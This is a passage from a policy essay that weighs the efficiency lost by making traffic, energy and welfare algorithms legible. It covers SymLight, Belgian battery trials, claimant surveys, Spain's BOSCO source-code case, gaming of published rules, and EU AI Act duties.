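| Price of SymLight against MPLight | −24.6% | −3.1% | −29.0% |
| Price of SymLight against TinyLight | −12.4% | −1.8% | −16.3% |

The legible controller was more efficient in every case, but comparing it with MPLight overstates its advantage. TinyLight is just as opaque and did better than MPLight on all three networks, so it is the fairer comparison. MPLight's results also varied widely, by about ±43 seconds at the first Hangzhou junction and ±81 seconds in Los Angeles.

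A short formula can beat a network that could, in principle, imitate it. Liao and colleagues suggest that a network's complexity can keep it from reliably learning such a simple policy. SymLight also trained directly on average travel time, whereas most neural controllers train on a local stand-in, such as the length of the queues at each junction. Some of SymLight's advantage may therefore come from training on the right target, which is unrelated to readability, but we can't tell from the comparison how much.

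Readable rules also differ in how well they perform. On a Manhattan network of 48 junctions, trips took 316 seconds under MaxPressure and 196 under MPLight, so a city that insisted on MaxPressure, the hand-written rule, would have had 61 percent longer trips. A variant of SymLight, which is also readable, got the time down to 193 seconds by searching for a good formula. A short formula that nobody has optimized can be much less efficient.

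Short formulas also seem to transfer better to new places. When the researchers took a formula from the second Hangzhou junction and used it in Los Angeles without retraining, average travel time was 462 seconds, about 13 percent worse than with a formula made for that city. MPLight got 50 percent worse after the same move. It has transferred better in other tests. *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MPLight's travel times rose by only about 2 percent on average after a move from Manhattan to Los Angeles, though individual results varied widely.

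Xie and colleagues instead recorded the decisions of five neural controllers and had a language model write short, readable formulas that would make similar ones. A checking step sent back formulas that broke the principles of traffic control, for instance by giving a lane less priority as it filled up. The program then gave each phase at each junction a small fixed bonus or penalty to match the neural controller's behavior there, and kept the formulas that did best on imitation and travel time combined. On average, the results matched or beat most of the neural controllers on travel time, but they did not beat TinyLight. Anyone can look up the bonuses and penalties, but a resident who asks why her phase has a penalty will learn only that it matches how the neural controller treated that phase.

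Interpretable controllers have not always performed as well. In 2020, Ault and colleagues designed one for a junction in Murray, Utah, that handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day. Its rule had to be monotonic, meaning that each sensor reading could move a phase's priority in only one direction. For example, if more stopped cars in the southbound lanes raised the southbound priority at one moment, they could never lower it at another. The rule had 352 adjustable numbers, 32 for each of 11 pairs of phases. An engineer could tell which way a change in traffic would push the signal, but would be unlikely to work out the result by hand.

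With its parameters tuned in advance, this rule performed about as well as a neural network, but the tuning took the equivalent of about 11 years of traffic to converge. Versions that learned while controlling traffic cut delay by up to 19.4 percent compared with an actuated signal, but a neural network trained the same way did better. Legibility reduced efficiency in that case because good readable rules existed but were hard to learn.

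All these results come from simulators, where researchers tested methods they had invented themselves. The two recent studies compared their methods with neural-network methods from 2019 to 2022, and neither included the language-model agents that now adjust signals in Beijing. A large city has thousands of junctions, and nobody has proved that one short formula could coordinate them or perform as well as stronger AI. Stronger AI could also reduce the efficiency lost to legibility, since Xie and colleagues got their formulas from a language model, and a better model might write better ones.

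### The price in energy

Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, went beyond simulation by building four copies of a house's electrical system in Belgium. Each had a real battery, solar panels and grid connection, but nobody lived there, and electric heaters imitated the household's appliances and a charging car. Four kinds of controller took turns running the systems, and the researchers added up the cost of electricity over 48 days.

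| Controller | Cost in the trial | Cost in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rules | €171.7 | €166.6 |
| Decision tree found by search | €171.7 | €169.9 |
| Predictive control | €172.8 | €157.8 |
| Neural network, still learning | €216.1 | €208.6 |

Predictive control forecasts the next day's demand and sunshine and calculates the cheapest plan. Engineers write its equations, so it is less opaque than a neural network, but a householder could not follow the calculation. In simulation it performed best, and the simple rules did 5.6 percent worse. In the trial, predictive control, the rules and the tree finished within 0.6 percent of one another, with the rules and the tree slightly ahead.

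Predictive control lost its lead partly because it needed more data and more code, some of which were faulty. After a meter failed at one house, the program read the previous day's records in the wrong order, forecast solar power for the middle of the night and charged the car too fast. The researchers found such errors by reproducing them in simulation, where these errors accounted for about half of the extra cost. They said the errors would otherwise have been hard to notice.

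The trees also had faults, but people could find them by reading the trees. At one house, the tree had learned from winter data to charge the battery from the grid after midnight, which was a poor strategy in a sunny spring. Replacing that branch with the simple rule would have saved €10.5 and put the trees ahead of everything else in the trial. Legibility makes this kind of repair possible, a benefit that a comparison of finished systems leaves out.

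The trial also suggests how much a stronger AI could save. A controller with perfect knowledge of the future would have kept energy costs to about €138. The simple rules would have cost only about 24 percent more, or 70 cents a day. *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems* (Ruddick, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, reports that the savings from smart control in electrified Belgian homes do not yet cover the average cost of installing it. Many households would therefore lose little by keeping rules they can understand.

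In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained neural controllers to run the battery of a German campus building, using about three months of data. The best controller saved €568 compared with the existing system. A decision tree that imitated it saved only €29, so switching to the tree lost 95 percent of the savings. Two of the other neural controllers did worse than the existing system, so using an opaque controller did not guarantee savings.

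The 95 percent penalty comes from using a rough copy of the neural network. The network could choose any charging current within a range, while the tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing. Butt and colleagues also fitted the tree to the network's decisions instead of searching for the tree that saved the most money. They meant the tree to explain the network and say it can't replace it.

Decision trees that copy an opaque controller more closely lose less of its efficiency. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, tested trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision points in a simulated house, and the larger ones performed nearly as well as the neural controller they imitated. A copy can even outperform the original. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, found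 that an opaque heating controller chose noticeably different temperatures in identical weather. They removed this randomness by building a tree from the controller's most frequent choices, and in simulation the tree saved 68 percent more energy than the original method.

Searching for a good decision tree from the start, as in the Belgian trial, gives a fairer estimate of the efficiency lost to legibility. *TreeC* (Ruddick, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2023) had already tested that method in simulation. On home heating it matched or beat the opaque controllers. On a small electricity grid its penalty score was 19.2, which was 18.5 percent higher than a neural controller's 16.2. A controller that acted at random scored 12,875, so both were close to perfect, and the gap between them may be too small for anyone to notice.

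### A faster answer or a right one

Benefit agencies have to weigh speed against mistakes. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about how many more wrongful refusals they would accept to get a quicker decision by AI (*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, 2025).

In the first American survey, respondents compared a civil servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly refuse 5 to 30 percent more people. They rated each combination from 0 (definitely a civil servant) to 100 (definitely AI). On average, they treated a week saved as worth 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful refusals. In Britain, where the question was about Universal Credit and a four-week wait, the figure was 5 points.

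British respondents accepted about twice as much error for each week saved, but a week was a quarter of their wait and an eighth of the American one. In both countries, cutting the wait by 1 percent was worth about 0.2 points of error. A third survey, which stated the time saved as a percentage, gave the same figure. People apparently judged the saving in proportion to the wait in the question, so an agency can't assume that Britain's "one week equals 5 points" applies elsewhere.

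Current claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide, by about 6 points on the 100-point scale in both countries. In the third survey, claimants gave wrongful refusals nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no clear difference.

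The hypothetical right of appeal that the Max Planck Society reported on came from the British survey, which told some respondents that they could appeal to a human official. The effect on the trade-off was too small to distinguish from chance. These respondents did accept that they could appeal, so disbelief does not seem to be the reason. They may have cared more about getting the right decision in the first place than about being able to appeal a wrong one.

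These are answers to hypothetical questions from an online panel, and they compare AI with civil servants, not legible systems with opaque ones. But they give some idea of how much delay people would accept to avoid wrongful refusals. The American rate implies that adding a week to every claim for notices and human checks would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 2.4 wrongful refusals per 100 claims.

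### Who should set the exchange rate

When an agency lowers the score at which a claim goes to an investigator, it catches more errors but also delays more honest people. Whoever sets this threshold decides how many delays one caught error is worth, even if the agency has never discussed the trade-off. That person is often a developer or a contractor.

A poll of the whole population would be more democratic, but most respondents would never face a wrongful refusal, and the surveys show that they misjudge those who do. Claimants know how a refusal affects them, but they do not pay for all the extra staff. They also disagree among themselves, and the average gap between claimants and non-claimants was small compared with the differences between individuals.

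An elected body seems the right one to decide on this trade-off, after hearing from claimants, and to state its decision in terms voters can check, such as a limit on the share of eligible people the agency refuses. Amsterdam's Participation Council could have debated such a limit without studying the model. An agency could also let each claimant choose between a quick automated decision and a slower human one. That would respect individual differences, but someone who needs the money for rent within days would have little choice but to take the quick one.

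An agency can reasonably weigh faster payments against mistakes when deciding how much to spend on preventing mistakes, but it should still correct any mistake it knows about. A person who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, and paying other people sooner does not compensate her for not receiving it.

### When legibility pays for itself

Mistakes that nobody catches do not show up in an agency's accounts. If it wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, its books show a saving. A fair comparison has to include what such mistakes cost the people affected:

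$$\text{cost per decision}=k+e\,\big[\,q\,c+(1-q)\,u\,\big]$$

Here $k$ is the running cost, including notices and reviewers, $e$ is the share of decisions that are wrong, and $q$ is the share of wrong decisions that someone catches. Correcting a caught mistake costs $c$, and an uncaught one costs $u$, most of which falls on the claimant. The example below uses invented figures and assumes that the legible system costs more to run and is less accurate.

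| | Opaque system | Legible system |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost per decision ($k$) | $20 | $30 |
| Wrong decisions ($e$) | 4% | 5% |
| Share of mistakes caught ($q$) | 10% | 40% |
| Cost of correcting a caught mistake ($c$) | $500 | $500 |
| Cost per decision, ignoring undetected mistakes | $22 | $40 |
| Undetected mistakes, as a share of all decisions | 3.6% | 3.0% |

The agency's accountants would see $22 against $40 and choose the opaque system. Once undetected mistakes count, the two systems cost the same when

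$$22+0.036\,u=40+0.030\,u$$

which gives $u$ = $3,000. If an undetected mistake does more than $3,000 worth of harm, the legible system is cheaper overall. At $5,000, which a few months' lost housing support could easily exceed, it saves $12 per decision, or $1.2 million a year for an agency that makes 100,000 decisions.

The result depends heavily on whether people catch more mistakes. If the legible system raises the share they catch from 10 percent to only 20, undetected mistakes rise to 4 percent of all decisions. The opaque system is then better however great the harm, because it leaves fewer mistakes undetected. In this example, people have to catch at least 28 percent of mistakes before the legible system can be the better choice. Since so few people appeal, an agency would probably not reach that share just by printing reasons on its letters. It would need advisers, an easy way to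 correct a record by phone, and its own checks on a random sample, which would also let it estimate how many mistakes it is missing.

If the readable model is as accurate as the opaque one, the break-even harm falls from $3,000 to about $1,300. The Swiss and American evidence suggests that readable models can often be this accurate. The table leaves out any losses from people who learn the rules in order to cheat, which would count against the legible system.

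### An opaque optimizer inside published limits

Sometimes the best system will be opaque. An extreme example would be a traffic controller that nobody can explain but that cuts everyone's travel time by 20 percent compared with the best readable one. A common compromise is to let such a system take any action that serves goals the operator publishes and stays within limits residents can read.

A trip that takes 24 minutes with the new controller takes 30 without it, so by the formula, refusing the controller would make the trip 25 percent longer. Someone who makes that trip twice a day, 250 days a year, would lose 50 hours. Few people would give up more than a working week each year to know why a light is red, and a city would need a very good reason to make them do so. Everybody gains from the new controller, so the usual complaint about a signal plan, that it delays one street for another's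 convenience, does not apply either.

It is hard to know whether everyone benefits. A city can easily show that the average has fallen by 20 percent, but to know that no street is worse off, it has to measure every street and count pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers as well as cars. The city should therefore decide whether to accept the controller based on what it can publish without understanding the network: whose time the score counts and how much, the longest anyone may wait, the minimum time to cross on foot, and the results for each street before and after. It should also introduce the controller for a trial period and keep a readable signal plan ready in case it has to switch back.

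Suppose the measurements show that the average fell by 20 percent but one neighborhood's trips took 10 percent longer. If the controller used a formula like SymLight's, residents might find the term responsible, as Järlström did for yellow lights. With the opaque controller, they can show that they are losing but can't learn why. They can still ask the council to give their delays more weight or set a tighter limit, and the engineers can retrain the controller and measure again. This is slower and clumsier, but it lets residents contest how the city shares out the delay, which is the choice that matters most to them. The opaque controller therefore seems acceptable for a gain of 20 percent, but it would not be for a gain of 2 percent, because a city can lose that much through one fault that nobody can find.

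The Belgian trial shows how such limits can fail. Ruddick and colleagues gave every controller a safety layer, a program that checked every five seconds whether the house was about to draw more power than its connection allowed, and reduced the charging if it was. All four controllers still went over the limit at times. The excess came to 594 watt-hours for the neural network and 27 for the decision trees. The safety layer relied on a partly inaccurate description of the batteries, some of which delivered less power when nearly empty than their makers' documents indicated. A published maximum wait at a junction could fail in the same way if a detector missed a cyclist. Residents therefore need to see both the limits and a record of how often the system broke them.

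Engineers can check a readable controller before anyone depends on it. An and colleagues tested every branch of their decision trees against rules such as "when the room is too cold, aim for a temperature above the present one", and corrected the branches that failed. With an opaque controller, an operator usually has to rely on external safeguards and monitor its behavior. For a simple requirement, however, such as never showing green to conflicting traffic, a safeguard can be enough.

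A city that accepts the opaque controller could still replace it later. Each year it could repeat the exercise of Xie and colleagues, searching for a short formula that imitates the controller, and adopt the formula once it comes within an agreed margin of the controller's performance, perhaps 2 percent. The city would then have a yearly measure of how much efficiency it would lose by switching, and could try to reduce that loss.

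A compromise that combines opaque forecasts with published rules suits power cuts fairly well. An opaque forecast of the load on each line does little harm if the company publishes the order of the cuts, the longest any home may go without power, and the homes it will spare. Residents can plan around those rules and object to them without knowing how the forecast works.

Promising limits on error rates works poorly for benefit decisions. An agency could promise that its model will wrongly flag no more than 3 percent of applicants, and no group much more often than another, and keep both promises. Those figures would help a council judge the system, but they wouldn't help Dana, who needs to learn that the agency has a second address on her file.

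## Secrecy, gaming and security

An agency could tell Dana about the second address on her file but still refuse to publish the points table that made it matter. Operators usually give three reasons for such refusals: people would game the rule, attackers would exploit the software, and the code is proprietary. A foundation in Madrid spent seven years disputing the security and property arguments with the Spanish government.

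### Spain's electricity discount

Spain takes 35 or 50 percent off the energy charge on poorer households' electricity bills. People qualify if they have a low income or belong to certain groups, such as large families and pensioners on the minimum pension. They apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program run by the energy ministry. BOSCO checks official records and reports that the applicant meets the conditions, does not meet them, or could not be checked.

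According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, the company has to follow BOSCO's answer, and BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal. This protects applicants' privacy, since the company doesn't see their tax records, but it also means that applicants aren't told why they were refused.

After the government tightened the rules, all existing recipients had to reapply for the discount by the end of 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* reports that about 1.5 million people had approval by then, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme, and that more than half a million applications had failed. Many of those refusals were presumably correct.

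The foundation, Civio, monitors public institutions and had built an online tool that helped people check whether they qualified. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* describes dozens of calls from people BOSCO had wrongly turned down. In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the national Transparency Council, which ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code.

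The specification and test cases were enough to reveal mistakes. If a widowed pensioner applied on grounds of income and was over the limit, BOSCO rejected her without checking whether her status qualified her anyway. It also asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Civio reported the errors to the government. Nobody has established how many of the half-million refusals were wrong, and the evidence of errors comes mostly from Civio, which was a party to the case. The first court to hear the case called the allegation unfounded.

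Civio still wanted the code, because a specification describes only what the programmers meant to build and would not show a fault like the one that gave Dana two addresses.

#### The case for keeping the code secret

The Transparency Council had withheld the code on copyright grounds alone. It had dismissed the ministry's security objection because the ministry gave no reasons for it, but the government gave reasons in court. A senior official in charge of the ministry's computer systems argued that someone with the code could look for a "zero-day" flaw, one that the defenders do not yet know about. Antivirus software would not recognize the attack, so the intruder would have time to reach BOSCO's data and the connected tax and social security databases. Applicants' records can show that they are disabled or have suffered gender-based violence. The official also warned that intruders might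 use the ministry's machines to mine cryptocurrency, a claim that Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* treats with some scorn.

Civio lost in December 2021 and again in April 2024, with costs totalling €3,500. Both courts accepted the security argument and held that copyright protected the code. They also thought that applicants did not need the code, because the law determines who gets the discount and anyone BOSCO wrongly refuses can appeal by proving that they meet the legal conditions.

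People overturned individual Robodebts this way while the scheme continued. The widow also has to suspect a mistake before she can appeal, and an unexplained refusal gives her little reason to suspect one.

#### What the Supreme Court decided

On September 11, 2025, the Tribunal Supremo reversed both rulings and cancelled the costs. Spain's transparency law lists interests that can justify withholding information, including public security and intellectual property. The court held that an authority relying on one of these interests must identify the harm that disclosure would do in the particular case, show that withholding is proportionate to that harm, and weigh the harm against the public interest in access. Judges must read the exceptions narrowly.

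Civio had argued that BOSCO could not be copyrighted because it was the law itself in another language, and nobody can own the law. The court disagreed and treated BOSCO as an ordinary copyrighted program. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the government had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to sell. The remaining risk of unauthorized copying was small enough to handle with conditions on access.

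The court could not reopen the finding that disclosure carries some risk, but it objected that the lower court had never weighed that risk against anything. The government's own experts had said that revealing the code makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. If that were enough to justify secrecy, no public body would ever have to disclose its code. The court added that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early and gives the authorities a reason to write safer software. It also noted that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

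The court weighed this limited risk against a program that decides on a social right for people short of money, gives no reasons when it refuses, and repeats any error across every similar application. No independent body supervised it. The court quickly rejected the other objections because the code contained no personal data and nobody had explained how disclosure would harm inspections or economic policy.

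The court gave Civio, not the public, access to the code, and suggested that the government could require confidentiality or forbid other uses. The ruling is therefore narrower than the order to release the code that Civio (2025) announced. The court held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, which leaves room for cases where a good explanation is enough. A commercial traffic controller that does not decide anyone's entitlement would differ from BOSCO in nearly every respect that the court relied on.

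#### Still no code

Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that the government had not handed over the code by the end of that year, and listed enforcing the judgment among its goals for 2026. Civio's case page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, still showed no delivery in August 2026. So there is no public evidence yet of whether the code contains further errors. Outsiders have learned about BOSCO's faults only from refused applicants and from the documents that the Transparency Council ordered released in 2019.

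### When a company owns the code

The Spanish answer on copyright works less well for software that a city buys. A company that spends years developing a signal controller has good reason to keep competitors from copying it, and cities benefit if companies keep investing.

In 2017 a federal judge in Houston considered a company's secret formula that the school district used to rate teachers and could use to dismiss them. The judge reasoned that if the secrecy denied teachers a fair process, the remedy was for the district to stop using the formula for such decisions, and the company could keep it secret. This seems right. A company is entitled to withhold code it owns, but a city can make inspection a condition of purchase, and a supplier that objects can decline to bid.

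Ownership also covers less than operators sometimes imply. A vendor may own the program that times the traffic lights, but it can hardly claim to own the city's decision to count a full bus as one vehicle, or the average wait on Mill Road.

### When gaming is the point

Property and security arguments mostly concern code, whereas the gaming argument applies even to a rule in plain language. A person has a reason to change something that a system measures when

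$$q\,b>c$$

where $b$ is what she gains if the change works, $q$ is the chance that it works, and $c$ is what it costs her. Publishing a rule raises $q$, because people no longer have to guess what the system rewards.

An operator that wants drivers to charge later can discourage them from doing so by keeping its rules secret. For example, a charge point might supply more power after nine in the evening, and a driver might value the faster charge at €3 and be willing to pay €1 to avoid waiting. If she knows the rule, she is certain that waiting will help, so she waits. If the rule is secret and she thinks there is a one in four chance that waiting will help, the expected gain is only 75 cents, so she plugs in at six with everyone else. In the Dutch charge point study, a few drivers talked of charging at other hours once they saw the rules. If the rule is public, too many drivers may start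 at exactly nine, but the operator can stagger the start times. Britain, for instance, requires home chargers to add a random delay of up to ten minutes by default.

Suppose a man is hiding a job from Dana's agency. His claim scores 7 points, and he stands to gain 3,600 if no investigator opens it. A forged letter from a landlord would cost him 200 and take 2 points off, making the claim look safer though it would be just as false. If the agency has published the table, he buys the letter. If he has to guess which of 20 documents matters, his expected gain is 180, which is less than the letter costs, so he doesn't bother. In this case, secrecy works as the agency hopes.

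In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky define gaming in roughly this sense, as a change that alters a system's estimate without altering what is being estimated. The driver who waits until nine reduces the load on the cable, so she is not gaming the system. Dana's letter lowers her score by the same 2 points as the forgery, but her letter is true. Hiding the table stops one casual forger, but it also stops every honest claimant who could have sent the letter in advance.

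#### Making a public rule harder to cheat

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the standard model, from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), the operator publishes a rule, and people then change their features if the benefit is worth the effort or expense. The operator can anticipate this and set a stricter rule. Dana's agency could investigate every claim with 5 points or more, which would catch the forger but also lead to an investigation of Dana, since she too would score 5 with her genuine letter. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed more generally that the more an operator guards against gaming, the more honest people have to do to pass, and that this burden can be greatest for groups that already find it hard to pass.

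Checking the evidence is often better than tightening the rule. If the agency phones landlords, the man needs a real accomplice, who might charge 4,000, making the forgery unprofitable even though the table is public. Facts that come from an employer or a tax office are also hard to fake. An agency therefore has the strongest reason to hide signals that are easy to fake and hard to check, and very little reason to hide the rest.

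Secrecy can also make a system less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied cases where people have to infer a hidden rule from other people's results. They identified conditions under which the hidden rule produces more errors than a published one designed with gaming in mind, and called the difference the "price of opacity". People who deserve to pass may fail because they misjudge what the rule requires.

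Colombia offers some of the best evidence that publication can do harm. It used a poverty score to decide who received welfare programs. Camacho and Conover (2011) found that after local officials received the formula, an unusual number of households suddenly scored just within the eligibility limit. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closely fought, which points to politicians seeking votes more than to households hiding their possessions. Keeping the formula from claimants would not have prevented this, because the people who abused it worked inside the system.

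### Britain's fraud models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, loans that cover the wait for a first payment. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal analysis obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis found differences in how the model selected people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out which groups fared worse because it believed fraudsters could use the details to game the system. It also said that a person always makes the final decision.

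Gaming is a real threat. In 2024, five people received prison sentences in England for taking more than £50 million in Universal Credit through thousands of false claims, backed by forged payslips, tenancy agreements and landlords' letters. When the Department for Work and Pensions refused a claim, the gang tried again until one succeeded. They didn't need a published rule because they could learn from their failures. An honest person with one claim and rent to pay can't do that.

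The case therefore supports hiding signals that are easy to fake from casual cheats more than from organized criminals. The department has also reported that its advances model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud risk. That supports using the model but doesn't show how much harm disclosure would do, and there seems to be little public evidence in Britain on that either way.

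Error rates by group are the hardest information to justify withholding. A fraudster who learned that the model wrongly flags older people more often could not change his age, though he might steal a younger person's identity. In Amsterdam, reporters published Smart Check's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants without giving anyone an obvious way to cheat. An agency could reasonably hide how much a forged letter would change an applicant's score, but it should publish how often it wrongly investigates each group.

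### What an attacker needs to know

Attacks on infrastructure have mostly depended on getting access. In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Ghena, Beyer and colleagues at the University of Michigan took control of a network of traffic signals with the road agency's permission. The radios had no encryption, the equipment still had its factory passwords, and the controllers had an open port meant for testing. They did not need to know why the main road got a longer green. A separate safety unit still stopped them from showing green to conflicting traffic. In Ukraine in December 2015, attackers used infected emails and stolen passwords to reach the controls of three electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

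Residents need different information, as the table shows.

| System | Helps an attacker | Helps a resident |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Passwords, network addresses, remote access points | Whose delay counts, the longest wait, results by street |
| Car charging | Control commands, live load on each cable | Priority rules, power delivered by neighborhood |
| Power cuts | Location of critical equipment, current weak points | Order of cuts, grounds for exemption, hours lost by neighborhood |
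| Electricity discount | Database credentials, security settings | Eligibility logic, reasons for refusal, error rates |

Knowing how a system works can sometimes help people attack it. Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues (2018) studied the code of an American signal controller that relies on position reports from connected cars. They worked out how it treated late arrivals, and used this in a simulation where a single car sending false reports made traffic 23.4 percent worse than it would have been without the system. Hiding the rule would still have left the city with a controller that one car could disrupt. Checking the reports against detectors in the road is a better remedy.

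Published schedules of power cuts can help criminals too. South African cities reported that thieves stole cables while the current was off. But residents relied on the schedules, and a thief can see that a street is dark without a schedule. A map of every circuit exempt from the cuts is more dangerous because it could lead an attacker to a hospital's supply. The company can show the map to an auditor and publish only neighborhood totals.

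### Software flaws that AI can find

AI can now find serious flaws in large programs much faster than human specialists could when the Spanish ministry wrote its report. In one respect this makes the ministry's fear more reasonable, because an attacker with BOSCO's code would need less skill and time. BOSCO runs on the ministry's own servers, so outsiders can't buy a copy to analyze, and keeping its code secret makes flaws harder for them to find. Secrecy protects a traffic controller less, because a criminal may be able to buy one secondhand and analyze it without the source code.

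The ministry, however, already has the full code, so it can run the same tools before disclosing the program and repair the flaws they find. After that, disclosure adds much less risk, though later tools may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Disclosure is harder to manage for an old system whose operator takes months to install a repair. Such an operator has grounds to delay releasing the affected parts until it has fixed them, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, it could keep postponing disclosure by neglecting the software.

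AI also makes inspection more useful to residents. When Civio asked for BOSCO's code in 2018, programmers and lawyers would have needed a long time to check it against the regulations. A language model can now compare the two and propose test cases, such as a widow whose income is over the limit, and a person can run those cases to see whether the suspected error is real. Fraudsters can also use AI to forge documents and probe hidden rules. On balance, these changes favor outside inspection, provided that the operator looks for flaws first, because secrecy is becoming a less reliable defense and independent checking is becoming easier.

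### Showing some of it to some people

Operators can usually give outsiders some access to their code without publishing all of it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in Germany, one person received the code of a popular website that compares parties' election platforms, but only for personal use. Another was allowed to read the code of an auditing tool on a screen at a ministry. Reading on a screen protects the code well but is a poor way to inspect it, because the reader cannot run it on test cases. Letting outsiders run the program in a secure room on test cases, such as invented applicants, would protect the code almost as well and reveal far more.

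The Spanish court's suggestions would let the government stop Civio from republishing BOSCO's code. If the confidentiality terms also stopped Civio from describing an error, the people affected would gain nothing from the inspection. An auditor should be free to publish findings without the operator's approval, after a short period for the operator to fix anything dangerous. The auditor should also be independent of the vendor and report on questions that residents have asked.

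Some information can be published after a delay, once it is no longer useful to people trying to cheat. A fraud department could publish a model's weights a year or two after retiring it, so that researchers and claimants' groups could see whom it had singled out and why. This works only if the next model uses different indicators, and it comes too late for anyone whose claim the old model held up. A city could likewise wait a few weeks before publishing records of the live state of its traffic signals, which would still show which streets had the longest waits.

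To get her rent money this month, Dana needs the agency to tell her which facts it used about her, though it can keep the points secret. An audit or a delayed release wouldn't get her the money in time. A gang that filed hundreds of claims could slowly piece together the list of facts from the letters it received. The agency can limit this by checking documents and looking for claims that share a bank account or phone number. Both checks would be useful even if its rules were secret.

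## What the law requires

Dana may be able to make the agency tell her which facts it used, depending on where she lives and how its software works. In the European Union, two laws could help her, though they offer very little to a driver stuck at a red light. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018.

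### An explanation of a decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, under conditions set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The operator must have made a decision using the output of a "high-risk" AI system, here meaning one used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI played and of the main elements of the decision.

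Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full list, which includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Claimants can ask the agency directly for an explanation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that they don't have to start legal proceedings first.

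Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are also on the list, but Article 86 expressly leaves them out. If an automatic safety system limited one household's electricity, the household could not use Article 86 to ask why.

This exception matters little to most residents. Article 86 covers decisions about individuals, while traffic and energy systems mostly affect people through settings that apply to many people at once. The side-street driver would therefore have no claim even if the EU removed the exception.

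Benefit claimants can fall outside Article 86 too. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Dana's points table is such a program, and so was the averaging behind the Robodebt benefits scandal, so Article 86 would cover neither.

If the agency replaced the table with the model made of 500 decision trees, Dana would have a better case. The agency could still argue that opening an investigation is not a decision about her benefit, or that a three-week delay is not serious enough. Article 86 does not settle either point. National law can also restrict the right.

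AlgoSoc is also concerned that suppliers could avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that their systems perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act denies this exemption to any system that profiles people. A program that gives people fraud scores therefore cannot qualify, even if its supplier says it only picks files for investigators.

### Assessments and registers

People have to know that AI was involved before they can ask for an explanation. The Act will require operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Two other duties in the Act could help residents who never receive an individual decision, but both have an exception for infrastructure.

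Before first using a high-risk system, a public body or a private company that provides public services must complete an impact assessment. It must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise the system and how people can complain. The European Commission's *Article 27* page shows that this duty does not cover the infrastructure systems listed in Annex III. A city that installs an AI signal controller therefore does not have to consider which streets might have longer waits, although a welfare agency must consider which groups its model might harm.

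According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, suppliers and public authorities must also register high-risk systems in an EU database. For benefits systems, the public will be able to read what a system is for, roughly what information it uses and how it works, and a summary of the impact assessment. Suppliers that declare their systems exempt must still register them. The Commission wanted to drop that requirement, but Cooley (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states refused.

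The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that traffic and energy systems go into national registers. Article 49 does not require countries to publish these registers, so each government will decide whether residents can read them.

These exceptions do more harm than the one in Article 86. A driver has little use for a letter about her own red light, but she could use an assessment comparing waiting times by street and a public entry showing whose delay the controller counts. The exceptions are presumably there for security, but security does not justify hiding such information.

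The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, including those for infrastructure, to document what a system "is designed to optimise for", how much its parameters matter and what trade-offs the designers made. For a traffic-control system, that is close to what residents need to object to a setting. But the documents are for regulators, and residents have no right to see them.

### When a traffic light is high-risk

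These duties apply to an infrastructure system only if it is a safety component. The European Commission tried to explain this term in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). A summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), sorts the guidelines' examples as follows.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
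| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyzes traffic flow but does not itself change anything |
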